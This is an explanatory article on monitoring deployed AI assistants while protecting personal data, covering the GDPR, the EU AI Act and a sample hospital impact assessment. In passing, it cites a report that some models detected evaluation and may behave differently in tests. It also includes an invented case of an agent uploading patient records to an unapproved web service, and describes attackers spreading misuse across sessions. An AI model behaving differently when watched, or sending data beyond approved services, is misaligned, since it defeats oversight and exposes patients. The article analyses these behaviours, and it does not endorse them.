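# Monitoring deployed AI systems without exposing personal data

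## Why deployed AI systems are monitored, and what the records contain

Monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system means collecting and examining information about it while people use it, to find misuse, malfunction or harm. The companies that build chatbots and AI assistants do this, as do many of the organisations that buy them. They want to know whether someone is using the system to write malicious software, whether its answers have become worse, and whether it has acted outside its instructions. Much of what they examine is text that people typed, which contains a lot of personal data (roughly, any information relating to an identified or identifiable person). Privacy-preserving monitoring is meant to detect harm without people seeing that data.

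### What happens to a message

Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant. Another company, called the provider, builds the AI model and runs it on its own servers. The hospital is called the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. A nurse asks the assistant to draft a discharge letter for a patient.

The hospital's software first combines the nurse's request with the hospital's standing instructions to the assistant and probably the patient's notes. The combined text is called the prompt. The hospital can keep a copy in a log, a stored record of what users sent to an AI system, what it answered and what it did. The prompt then travels to the provider, sometimes through a third company's equipment. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's American and European addresses on OpenAI's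 behalf. On the provider's servers, the model computes an answer, and classifiers, programs that sort an input into categories such as harmless or suspected attack, check the exchange. The provider then sends the letter back to the nurse.

A provider may hold two kinds of records. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. It keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. It also keeps what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to store to work, such as a conversation that the user may reopen. Some of this data stays until the customer deletes it.

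An assistant creates more records when it is an agent, a system that takes actions such as searching a mailbox or sending a file. Each step can pull new documents into the prompt, and any outside service that the agent contacts keeps what it receives under its own rules. Consumer assistants may also store a "memory" of the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of memory entries without an explicit request from the user.

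The provider's software processes everything users enter, but whether a person reads any of it depends on the provider and the contract. Google tells users of its Gemini apps that human reviewers, including some who work for outside contractors, read some of the data, and asks them not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, does not give its employees access to consumer conversations by default, except when a user agrees to share a conversation as feedback or when designated staff need to enforce its usage policy. For business customers, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a system in which staff open content only under a published reason code and software records each view of the content the system covers. Automated safety checks are not recorded this way because no person views the content. Some customers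 get zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store their prompts and answers after processing, with stated exceptions. These are all the companies' own accounts of their practices.

The hospital can read its own logs without asking the provider. Outsiders get access in other ways. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) points out that companies share chat logs with researchers and prepare them for advertising, that some logs end up in public datasets, and that courts have ordered logs to be kept.

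### Why testing before release is not enough

Providers test their models before release, using standard sets of tasks and people who try to make the model misbehave. But *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use Claude, notes that testers can check only for the problems they think of. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that the model will pass it again. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) adds that performance can change when someone connects the system to other tools, such as a web browser, or uses it in a new setting. It compares AI with medicines, because the US Food and Drug Administration continues to monitor their effects on the population after sale.

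*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. This raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Reviewing conversations one at a time can also miss misuse. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation revealed the network, and Anthropic banned it after the pattern across accounts came to light.

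### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026) sorts monitoring into six kinds. The questions below follow its definitions, and the hospital examples are invented.

| Kind | Question | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Did advice on drug doses change after an update? |
| Operations | Does the service run steadily across its infrastructure? | How often does the assistant fail to respond at night? |
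| Human factors | Are the answers good, and can people understand what the system is doing? | Do nurses sign draft letters without checking them? |
| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | Is somebody writing malicious software with a staff login? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and policies? | Do patient records go only to approved services? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do patients across the region get care sooner? |

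Rao and colleagues derived these categories from published papers and workshop statements. They drafted categories from 23 papers and had three language models propose others from the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. They put the total at over 250, although those figures add up to 216. Two reviewers then coded the workshop statements, and the team expanded the literature to 87 papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The result is good evidence of what worried practitioners in mid-2025, but it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

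The six kinds of monitoring need very different amounts of personal data. Response times and error counts are enough for most operational monitoring, and a list of destination addresses can show whether records went only to approved services. Security and human factors are harder to judge without the text, or at least something computed from it.

Rao and colleagues list privacy among the obstacles to monitoring, under the heading "Monitoring may infringe security and privacy", but offer no solutions. One workshop participant asked whether reviewing logs could establish that a system was reliable, and how to do that while preserving privacy. Rao and colleagues record no answer. They cite a warning from the literature on agents that an identifier that names nobody may still expose the user, because the times and details in an incident report can point to one person. Privacy also makes it harder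 to share what monitors find. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and its promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. Participants also wanted to know whether a system's users were children or doctors, since that changes what is at stake, without collecting anything that identified them.

### What people put into the logs

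Logs from AI systems contain more that people would hesitate to say aloud than most logs from ordinary business software. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as a source of mental health support, participants said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and free of judgment. In the United States, the confidentiality rules that bind licensed clinicians do not cover those chats, and a court can subpoena them.

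KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. About a third (32%) had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of these, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, or 13% of all adults, but 65% of those who had done so said they were concerned about its privacy. Among those who used AI for health, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

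Studies of real conversations also find that users often share personal data. Zaman and Garimella used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users and found personal information in 34.5% of them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations, but in only 22% of individual turns, and in 51% of conversations about health. The 34.5% is a share of messages and the 35% a share of conversations, so their closeness is a coincidence. Together, the studies support only a per-message rate somewhere between a fifth and a third. Zaman and Hoque, working with the same donors as Zaman and Garimella, found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. About three quarters of those donors were under 35, and all had agreed to share their histories for research, so the figures may not apply to, for example, hospital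 staff at work.

Context makes chat text even more revealing. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), people may disclose sensitive facts in a chat along with surrounding detail that is often missing elsewhere. A search for a drug's side effects contains a few words, while a chat on the same subject may include the diagnosis, the other medicines, a quarrel with a spouse about it and the name of the clinic.

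Some of the people in the logs never used the system. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of those were about somebody other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. Agents bring in more of these people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) reviewed 58 studies and describes how friends and colleagues enter an assistant's records through the user's emails, calendar and documents. An agent searching a mailbox for one invoice may go through years of other people's messages. There is little research on this, as only eight of the 123 ways of involving other people that the review coded were of this kind, and most of the rest concerned people who used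 or dealt with an assistant directly. None of the bystanders in these records agreed to a provider's terms, and most do not know that a record exists.

### The tension as an argument

Tamkin and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between users' privacy and the provider's need to understand how people use its system. This tension can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Some harms show only in the content of conversations, or only in a pattern across many conversations over time.
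2. To see the content or the pattern, someone must collect the conversations and, for a pattern, keep them.
3. The collected conversations reveal identifiable people to whoever holds them.
4. Whoever holds such records can misuse them, leak them or have to hand them over.

It follows that monitoring which catches these harms puts at risk the people in the records, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

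OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that attackers probe safeguards repeatedly, work through several accounts and disguise threats as routine research, so their intentions may become clear only when someone views many interactions together. OpenAI made this claim while announcing a product that depends on it, but the spam network on Claude is an actual example. Records can also be misused, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. Leaks can happen without an attacker. In one case that Chen and colleagues report, two people ran the same AI application in separate sessions on a shared server, and its temporary store did not distinguish between them. A subpoena or court order can also force a holder to hand records over.

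A provider could accept the conclusion and stop monitoring, but some harms would then go undetected. To keep monitoring, it has to weaken a premise, and the available techniques weaken different ones. Watching network traffic weakens the claim that harm shows only in content, because a monitor can detect a file being sent to an unknown address from its destination and size. Other monitors use a model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while processing a text. These weaken the claim that someone must collect the conversation, because a program can score the activations as the model computes them and store only the score.

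Several techniques aim to protect people's privacy even when their text is collected. Redaction masks names and other identifying details. Aggregation reports on groups of conversations, and differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Confidential computing processes the full text in an isolated part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot look into. If the records stay with the customer, the provider cannot misuse them or hand them over, although the customer still can. Staged human review also reduces the risk of misuse by having a few people read a few conversations, and only after software has narrowed the search.

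### Four invented cases

How well any of this works depends on the harm. Four invented events in the hospital differ in where the evidence lies.

In the leak, a clerk asks the assistant, working as an agent, to put a spreadsheet of follow-up appointments in order. The agent uploads several hundred patient records to a file-conversion service it found on the web, which the hospital has never approved. Nobody intended harm, and the clerk's request and the finished spreadsheet both look innocent, but the transfer leaves a trace in the agent's record of actions and another in the network traffic.

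An attacker can spread an attack over many sessions. For example, an outsider could use a radiographer's stolen login for forty sessions over several weeks, each with a modest technical question that any hospital's computer staff might ask. Together, the answers make a tool for breaking into the hospital's systems. A classifier that examines one session at a time would flag nothing, and a provider that deletes each session after answering could not connect them. The same log also contains the real radiographer's own honest questions.

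The decline involves no misuse and no suspicious conversation. After the provider updates the model, the assistant's advice on drug doses gets slightly worse for patients with kidney disease, though most individual answers still look reasonable. To find the fault, someone has to compare many answers from before and after the update, know which ones concerned kidney patients, and have a standard for the right answer. Rao and colleagues list the lack of correct answers to check against as a separate barrier, since these often arrive late, are expensive or never come. A patient's kidney disease status is itself health data.

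In the example of a threat, a hospital porter tells the assistant late one evening that he is going to hurt a colleague, whom he names, when her shift ends on Friday. That message is the only evidence. Traffic patterns and monthly totals will not reveal the threat in time, and a classifier that flags the message cannot tell whether he means it, is quoting someone or is venting. A person probably has to read the conversation. To respond usefully, the hospital must also learn who wrote the message and whom he meant, which redaction would have removed.

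## What privacy by design requires of a monitoring system

Privacy by design means building the protection of personal data into a system from the start, so that people keep their privacy without having to do anything. Before switching on a monitor for the hospital's assistant, the hospital and the provider decide what the monitor may record, who may see the records and when software deletes them. A Canadian regulator developed the idea, and the European Union (EU) has since made it a legal duty. The EU's AI Act will also require some of the same organisations to keep logs for at least six months, which can seem to conflict with that duty.

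### Cavoukian's seven principles

Ann Cavoukian developed privacy by design and promoted it while she was Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. Her paper *The 7 Foundational Principles* states the principles in general terms. The examples in the table apply them to the hospital's monitor.

| Principle | Example for the hospital's monitor |
|---|---|
| Proactive, not reactive | The hospital decides what to record before the first nurse logs in, rather than after a leak. |
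| Privacy as the default | The monitor stores no text unless someone gives a reason for storing it. |
| Privacy embedded into design | Software deletes old records, so nobody has to remember to do it. |
| Full functionality | The monitor still catches the harm it exists to catch. |
| End-to-end security | Encryption and deletion cover backups and copies as well as the main log. |
| Visibility and transparency | An outside auditor can check that the monitor works as the hospital announced. |
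| Respect for user privacy | Nurses can find out what the monitor holds about them and correct it. |

Cavoukian wanted organisations to apply the principles "with special vigour" to medical and financial data. An international resolution invited privacy commissioners to work the principles into legislation. Cavoukian notes in *Privacy by Design* that in 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission made the approach one of its three recommended practices for online privacy.

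Full functionality is the hardest principle to apply to monitoring. Cavoukian calls "privacy vs. security" a false dichotomy and asks designers to find a solution that serves both. That often works, as with error counts and destination addresses. It works less well for the porter's threat, which at least a program has to read. Cavoukian's wording leaves room for such cases, since she describes trade-offs as "often" unnecessary. The principle is a good reason to look for a better design before giving up any privacy, but it can't guarantee that one exists.

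### The legal duty in Article 25

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. When a nurse asks an AI system for a discharge letter, the hospital is the controller and the system's provider is normally its processor.

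Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. Data protection by design means that the controller must take measures to put the GDPR's principles into effect, both when it plans the processing and throughout it. Data protection by default means that the controller must process only the data necessary for each purpose, which covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it.

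The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) explain what the authorities expect. The controller may choose its own techniques but must be able to show that they work, for example by measuring false positives and false negatives. A hospital that buys a redaction tool should therefore know how many names the tool misses.

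Controllers must also take account of the "state of the art", meaning effective technology that is available on the market. A technique that exists only in research papers doesn't yet count. Once a better method is on sale, a monitor that used to comply may no longer comply. Controllers can choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but they can't use cost to justify having no effective measure.

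These duties begin when the hospital chooses what to buy. The EDPB advises controllers to assess the risks of off-the-shelf software and switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit the purpose. For an AI assistant, this could include a memory feature that stores facts about patients across sessions. Article 25 does not directly bind software makers unless they are controllers themselves, so much depends on what customers demand in their contracts. A European standard, *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), lets a manufacturer declare that a product meets a list of requirements, but the EDPB expects controllers to check for themselves that a standard suits their case.

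Privacy by design overlaps with security but goes further. A company could encrypt every conversation perfectly and still break several of the GDPR's principles by keeping them all for ten years and letting its marketing staff read them. Privacy by design also differs from a privacy policy, which only describes what an organisation does with data. When a controller uses data in many ways, the EDPB considers a general policy on a website insufficient even for transparency, and wants people to get the relevant information when they enter their data.

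### Purpose, quantity and time

Under purpose limitation, a controller must name its purposes before it collects anything and must not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. If the hospital keeps login records to detect stolen accounts, it can't use them to rank nurses by how fast they finish their letters. In an EDPB example, a company wants to buy customer software that could also analyse customers' purchasing power for advertising. The company has to match each function to a purpose and must not use any function it can't match. The hospital could do the same with its monitoring software. It could also encrypt the records for each purpose under a separate key, so that reusing them would take a deliberate decision.

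Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires. The controller first asks whether it needs personal data at all, and then whether less detailed or aggregated data would do. In another of the EDPB's examples, a transport company planning its timetables needs to know which routes people travel but not who travels them, so it stores the routes without the ticket number. In thinly populated areas, a single route might still identify someone, so the company removes the beginning and end of the route.

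The same reasoning gives different results for different monitors. To measure how often the assistant fails at night, the hospital can drop the user's account from the record. To find an attack spread over forty sessions, it has to know that the sessions came from the same account. It can replace the login with a code and store the key that links them elsewhere, which gives pseudonymised data. Dropping the code as well would protect the radiographer slightly better but make the attack undetectable.

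The EDPB also wants controllers to avoid making more copies of personal data than necessary. This applies to AI logs because a prompt that contains a patient's notes is a copy of part of the patient's record. In the EDPB's hospital example, only staff treating a patient can open the file, and access is limited to a small group once the patient has gone home and billing is complete. A searchable log of prompts would let the IT department read the same notes without any of those restrictions.

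The storage limitation principle sets no fixed retention period. The controller must be able to justify the period it chooses, and software should delete or anonymise the data when that period ends. A monitoring system usually needs several periods. The controller can keep error counts for years, but the text of an unflagged conversation may have no use after a few weeks. Keeping all data for as long as one type of record needs would breach the principle.

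### A legal basis for watching

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR and must choose it before processing starts. Consent rarely suits monitoring because employees can't easily refuse their employer, attackers would refuse, and nobody can ask every patient who appears in a prompt. Companies therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests. Public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital would normally rely on the task that national law gives it.

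The test for legitimate interests has three steps. Suppose the provider wants to detect attacks like the one with the radiographer's login.

1. The provider must have a real and lawful interest. Stopping people from using its model to build hacking tools qualifies, and the GDPR's own recitals name network security as an example.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. Keeping every customer's text for a year fails if a score for each session, linked across sessions, would find the attack just as well.
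3. The interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people in the data. The provider has to consider what nurses and patients would expect, how sensitive the text is and what a leak would do to them. The EDPB asks for particular attention to imbalances of power and to children. Safeguards such as early deletion count in the provider's favour.

Most of the argument is usually about necessity, which is also the step that new technology changes most. A provider could once argue that it had to store text because nothing else would reveal a pattern. That argument fails if a less intrusive method that works as well reaches the market.

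Processing health data requires more than a legal basis under Article 6. Article 9 prohibits processing health data and other "special categories", including data on religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of its exceptions applies. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Chat logs are almost always collected this way. A classifier can also create health data, because the label "possible self-harm" on an account is information about a person's health even when the monitor stores none of the text.

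The hospital can rely on exceptions. One covers providing care and managing health services, if the people handling the data are bound to secrecy. Another covers the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices, where EU or national law provides for it. Neither fits a technology company that searches its customers' text for hackers. This is probably the weakest legal point of misuse monitoring by providers in Europe. Not storing the text doesn't solve the problem, because scanning it with software is also processing. One solution is for the provider to scan as the hospital's processor, under a contract that names misuse detection as part of the service.

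A narrower exception took effect in July 2026 with Article 4a of the AI Act. It lets providers and deployers process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect people's health and safety. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must pseudonymise the data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Worse dose advice for kidney patients could arguably count as such a bias. The hospital could then use the patients' records to investigate it but couldn't send them to the provider under this exception.

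### When an impact assessment is compulsory

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and lists large-scale processing of health data as one such case. European regulators also use nine criteria to identify high-risk processing, including systematic monitoring, sensitive data, new technology and vulnerable people, such as patients and employees. Processing that meets two of them usually requires an assessment, and a monitor that reads a hospital's prompts meets at least four.

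The assessment must cover the processing and its purposes, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks to people, and the measures against those risks. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The EDPB expects controllers to keep reviewing their processing as risks change, so a provider's update to the model or the monitor should prompt another review.

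### Pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has also adopted a position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (24 November 2026). The current GDPR still applies in full.

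Several of the proposed changes would affect monitoring. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council supports an exception, with added safeguards, for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, and also supports a single EU list of processing likely to pose a high risk. Whether "operating" an AI system includes watching for misuse would matter a great deal to providers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's commentary, organisations would have 96 hours to report a data breach instead of the current 72, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk.

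The most disputed proposal concerns legitimate interests. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the objections of noyb, the campaign group of the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. According to noyb, a new Article 88bis would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest, which would make processing for AI generally lawful whatever its purpose. If so, a provider that monitors its users would pass the third step of the test much more easily. Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for a special provision because existing guidance already allows legitimate interests as a basis for AI. Even with the presumption, a provider would still have to justify how much text it keeps and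 for how long, because minimisation and storage limitation are separate rules.

Accounts also differ on pseudonymised data. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council kept the definition of personal data and added an Article 25a to clarify when pseudonymised data falls under it. The Paypers, following noyb, describes a narrower definition that would often leave out user IDs and IP addresses. Both may be describing the same effect, where a log could be personal data for the hospital, which holds the key, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Free text seldom falls outside the definition so easily, because its details can identify people without a key.

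### Laws that require logs and reports

The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, pushes towards collecting data. Its main logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment and emergency triage. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that one of those laws requires an outside body to assess before sale.

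The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The table shows the duties that matter for monitoring and their current dates.

| Duty | Who must do it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12: the system must be able to record events automatically | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
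| Article 19: keep the logs for at least six months | Provider, for logs under its control | Same dates |
| Article 26: monitor the system in use and keep logs for at least six months | Deployer, for logs under its control | Same dates |
| Article 72: collect and analyse data on performance after sale | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Article 73: report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 August 2026, but see below |
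| Article 5: prevent the generation of child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent | Provider of a system that could foreseeably generate them | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the later dates. Until then, the two articles cover almost no systems. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, instead of the binding template the original Act required.

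Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the omnibus largely cosmetic and thinks it only gives the EU more time. She objects that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. The delay means that European hospitals will run AI assistants without the Act's logging rules for at least another year, and in many cases longer.

Some duties already apply. Since 2 December 2026, a provider whose system could foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, has needed reasonable safeguards against it. The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, list "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. They add that providers that keep control of their system, for example by offering it through a website, could follow up on misuse while fully complying with privacy law.

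Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the Act. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, but developers must work out for themselves how to monitor privately.

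The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as the best-known chatbots. It can also order the operators of these systems to keep all data it considers necessary to check compliance. National authorities still supervise medical devices.

### Whether the two sets of duties conflict

The claim that nobody can obey both the AI Act and the GDPR is true only if the AI Act covers the system, the system's logs contain what people typed, the GDPR forbids keeping that text for six months, and the same organisation owes both duties.

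An assistant that drafts letters and sorts spreadsheets is probably not high-risk, so the AI Act's logging duties wouldn't cover it. If a company sold the assistant to recommend drug doses, it would probably count as a medical device, and the duties would begin in August 2028. The Commission may limit some of these duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

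Article 12 requires a system to record events that help to identify risks and to monitor how the system works. For most systems it doesn't mention the text of inputs, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in the street, the log must include the input data that led to a match. This suggests that lawmakers deliberately chose not to require stored input for other systems. An event log for a dosing assistant could hold the time, the model version, a code for the account, the documents the assistant opened and any safety signal, without any text from the conversation.

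A log must still contain enough information to serve its purpose. If it recorded that a doctor accepted a dose but not the dose itself, the hospital could not use it to detect the decline in the quality of advice for kidney patients. The hospital could record the drug, the dose and a broad band for kidney function as separate fields. These fields still contain health data, but much less than the patient's notes and the doctor's questions. A duty to log events may therefore require some content, though seldom the whole text.

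The GDPR sets no maximum retention period, so the AI Act's six-month period for keeping logs does not exceed one. The six months apply unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The omnibus also reworded Article 2(7) to state that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. Once the logging duty applies, it gives the organisation a legal basis for keeping the required logs, but not for keeping extra text because it might be useful.

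Responsibility is often split between organisations. Under the AI Act, each keeps the logs that it controls. If a hospital controls all the logs, it must keep them, and the system's provider depends on the hospital for the data it needs under Article 72. The two should set out this arrangement in a contract.

The provider can also change. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that built the model. A hospital that uses a general assistant for dosing, making it a high-risk system, could itself become the provider. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited high-risk use. Hospitals should check for such a prohibition before they extend what an assistant does.

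Under the GDPR, the provider can be both a processor, when it drafts the letter, and a controller, when it examines the same prompt for its own purposes. As a controller, it needs its own legal basis, exception for health data and impact assessment. The hospital must still check that its processors handle the data properly.

European lawmakers and regulators treat the two laws as applying together. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint opinion on the omnibus in January 2026. The omnibus lets a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some deployers. The legal conflict is therefore small, but a log can satisfy both laws and still record too little to reveal the harm. Minimisation doesn't require the hospital to accept such a log, because it allows whatever data the purpose needs.

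### A short impact assessment for the hospital

Suppose the hospital is a public one in an EU country, and its assistant handles 6,000 conversations a day (all figures here are invented). After a newspaper report about stolen logins, the security manager proposes storing every prompt and answer for a year and letting all twelve people in the IT department search them. The hospital's data protection officer assesses the plan.

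The log would grow to about 2.2 million conversations, most of them containing patient data. The stated purpose, "security and quality", is too vague to show what data the hospital needs. The officer asks for specific purposes, and the staff name four: finding leaks of patient records, finding attacks with stolen logins, noticing when medical advice gets worse, and responding to threats of violence.

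**Necessity.** None of the four purposes requires a year of searchable text. Leaks show up in the agent's record of transfers, and a decline shows up in structured fields. Detecting an attack spread over weeks requires a link between sessions but not, at first, their text. Responding to a threat requires the text immediately, but hardly at all a month later.

The log would let computer staff read notes that the hospital's own rules hide from most doctors. Managers might use it to judge employees, and a thief who got into it would have a year of the hospital's most sensitive text. Wrong accusations are also likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, it flags 30 a day. With one real threat a month, staff would open about 900 innocent conversations to find it.

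**Measures.** The officer replaces the single log with four kinds of record.

| Purpose | What the monitor records | How long | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Destination and size of each transfer, with an account code | Six months | Security team |
| Attacks | A safety signal for each session, with an account code. Encrypted text in a separate store | Signals six months, text 30 days | Two named people together, and only for a flagged account |
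| Worse advice | Drug, dose, kidney-function band and model version, without names or account codes | Three months | Hospital pharmacists |
| Threats | An immediate alert with the conversation attached | Seven days after a false alarm, otherwise until the case closes | The duty officer, day and night |

The hospital would now hold the text of about 180,000 conversations at any time, roughly a twelfth of the number originally planned. The duty officer's access at night also follows from the EDPB's guidelines, under which controllers should make sure that data is available to people who need it in critical situations. The hospital also forbids using any of these records to appraise staff and tells employees what the monitor records.

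Some risk remains. If an attack takes six weeks to raise an alarm, the text of its first sessions will already have been deleted, although the hospital will still have the signals from them and can use these to decide whether to keep the account's later text for longer. An unusual drug on a particular date might still identify a kidney patient, so the pharmacists treat their table as personal data. The classifier produces 30 false alarms a day. The officer therefore allows threat alerts only for explicit threats against a person, accepts that this will miss vaguer ones, and asks for a count of false alarms after a month. If the number stays high, the hospital has to change the monitor or consult the authority.

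The provider needs to assess its own search for misuse separately. The hospital can require this in the contract and ask to see the result.

### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in national law when it left the EU, including Article 25 and the impact assessment, but has no equivalent of the AI Act's logging duties. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which include preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A company that relies on one of them has to show that the processing is necessary but can skip the balancing step. A British provider would therefore find it easier to justify passing on the porter's threat. Public bodies can't use the list for their official tasks, and health data still needs a separate exception.

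California's Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to collect, use and keep personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose, but they don't need to find a legal basis before processing it. Consumers can limit some uses of sensitive data. The Act covers larger businesses and excludes much medical information that health privacy laws protect, so it affects chatbot companies more than hospitals. A separate law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. That law sets no minimum period for keeping users' conversations.

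## What makes a conversation anonymous

The GDPR protects only information about identifiable people, so it does not apply to a truly anonymous log. The provider could keep such a log indefinitely and share it with anyone. Companies often try to anonymize logs by redacting them. Software can mask names quickly, but a patient's job, town and illness can still reveal who she is, and language models that search the web have made such identification easy.

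### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymised data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and opinions count as well as facts. A nurse's complaint to the assistant about the night shift is personal data if someone can work out who wrote it.

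Article 4 also defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Recital 26 describes anonymous information as information that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, including personal data altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, as the law firm SKW Schwarz notes in *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026).

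| Category | The same event in the hospital's log |
|---|---|
| Personal | Login "m.keller" asked about morphine doses at 02:14 on 3 March. |
| Pseudonymised | User 4471 asked about morphine doses at 02:14 on 3 March. The security team keeps the list of codes. |
| Anonymised | Staff asked 212 questions about morphine doses in March. |

A transcript with the names masked is still personal data if the rest of the text identifies one person, or if whoever holds it also has the original.

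Whether a conversation is anonymous depends on how hard it would be to identify a person from it. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if the controller or someone else has a means of identifying them and is reasonably likely to use it. One such means is singling out, or picking one person's record out from the rest. Whether someone is reasonably likely to use a means depends on its cost, the time it takes, the technology available when the data is processed and how that technology is likely to develop. The EU's Court of Justice does not regard a means as reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

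The Court has applied this test to text without names. In *OC v Commission* (2024), it asked whether readers could identify the unnamed subject of an EU body's press release by combining the release with information on the internet. The same question arises for every redacted conversation.

### EDPS v SRB

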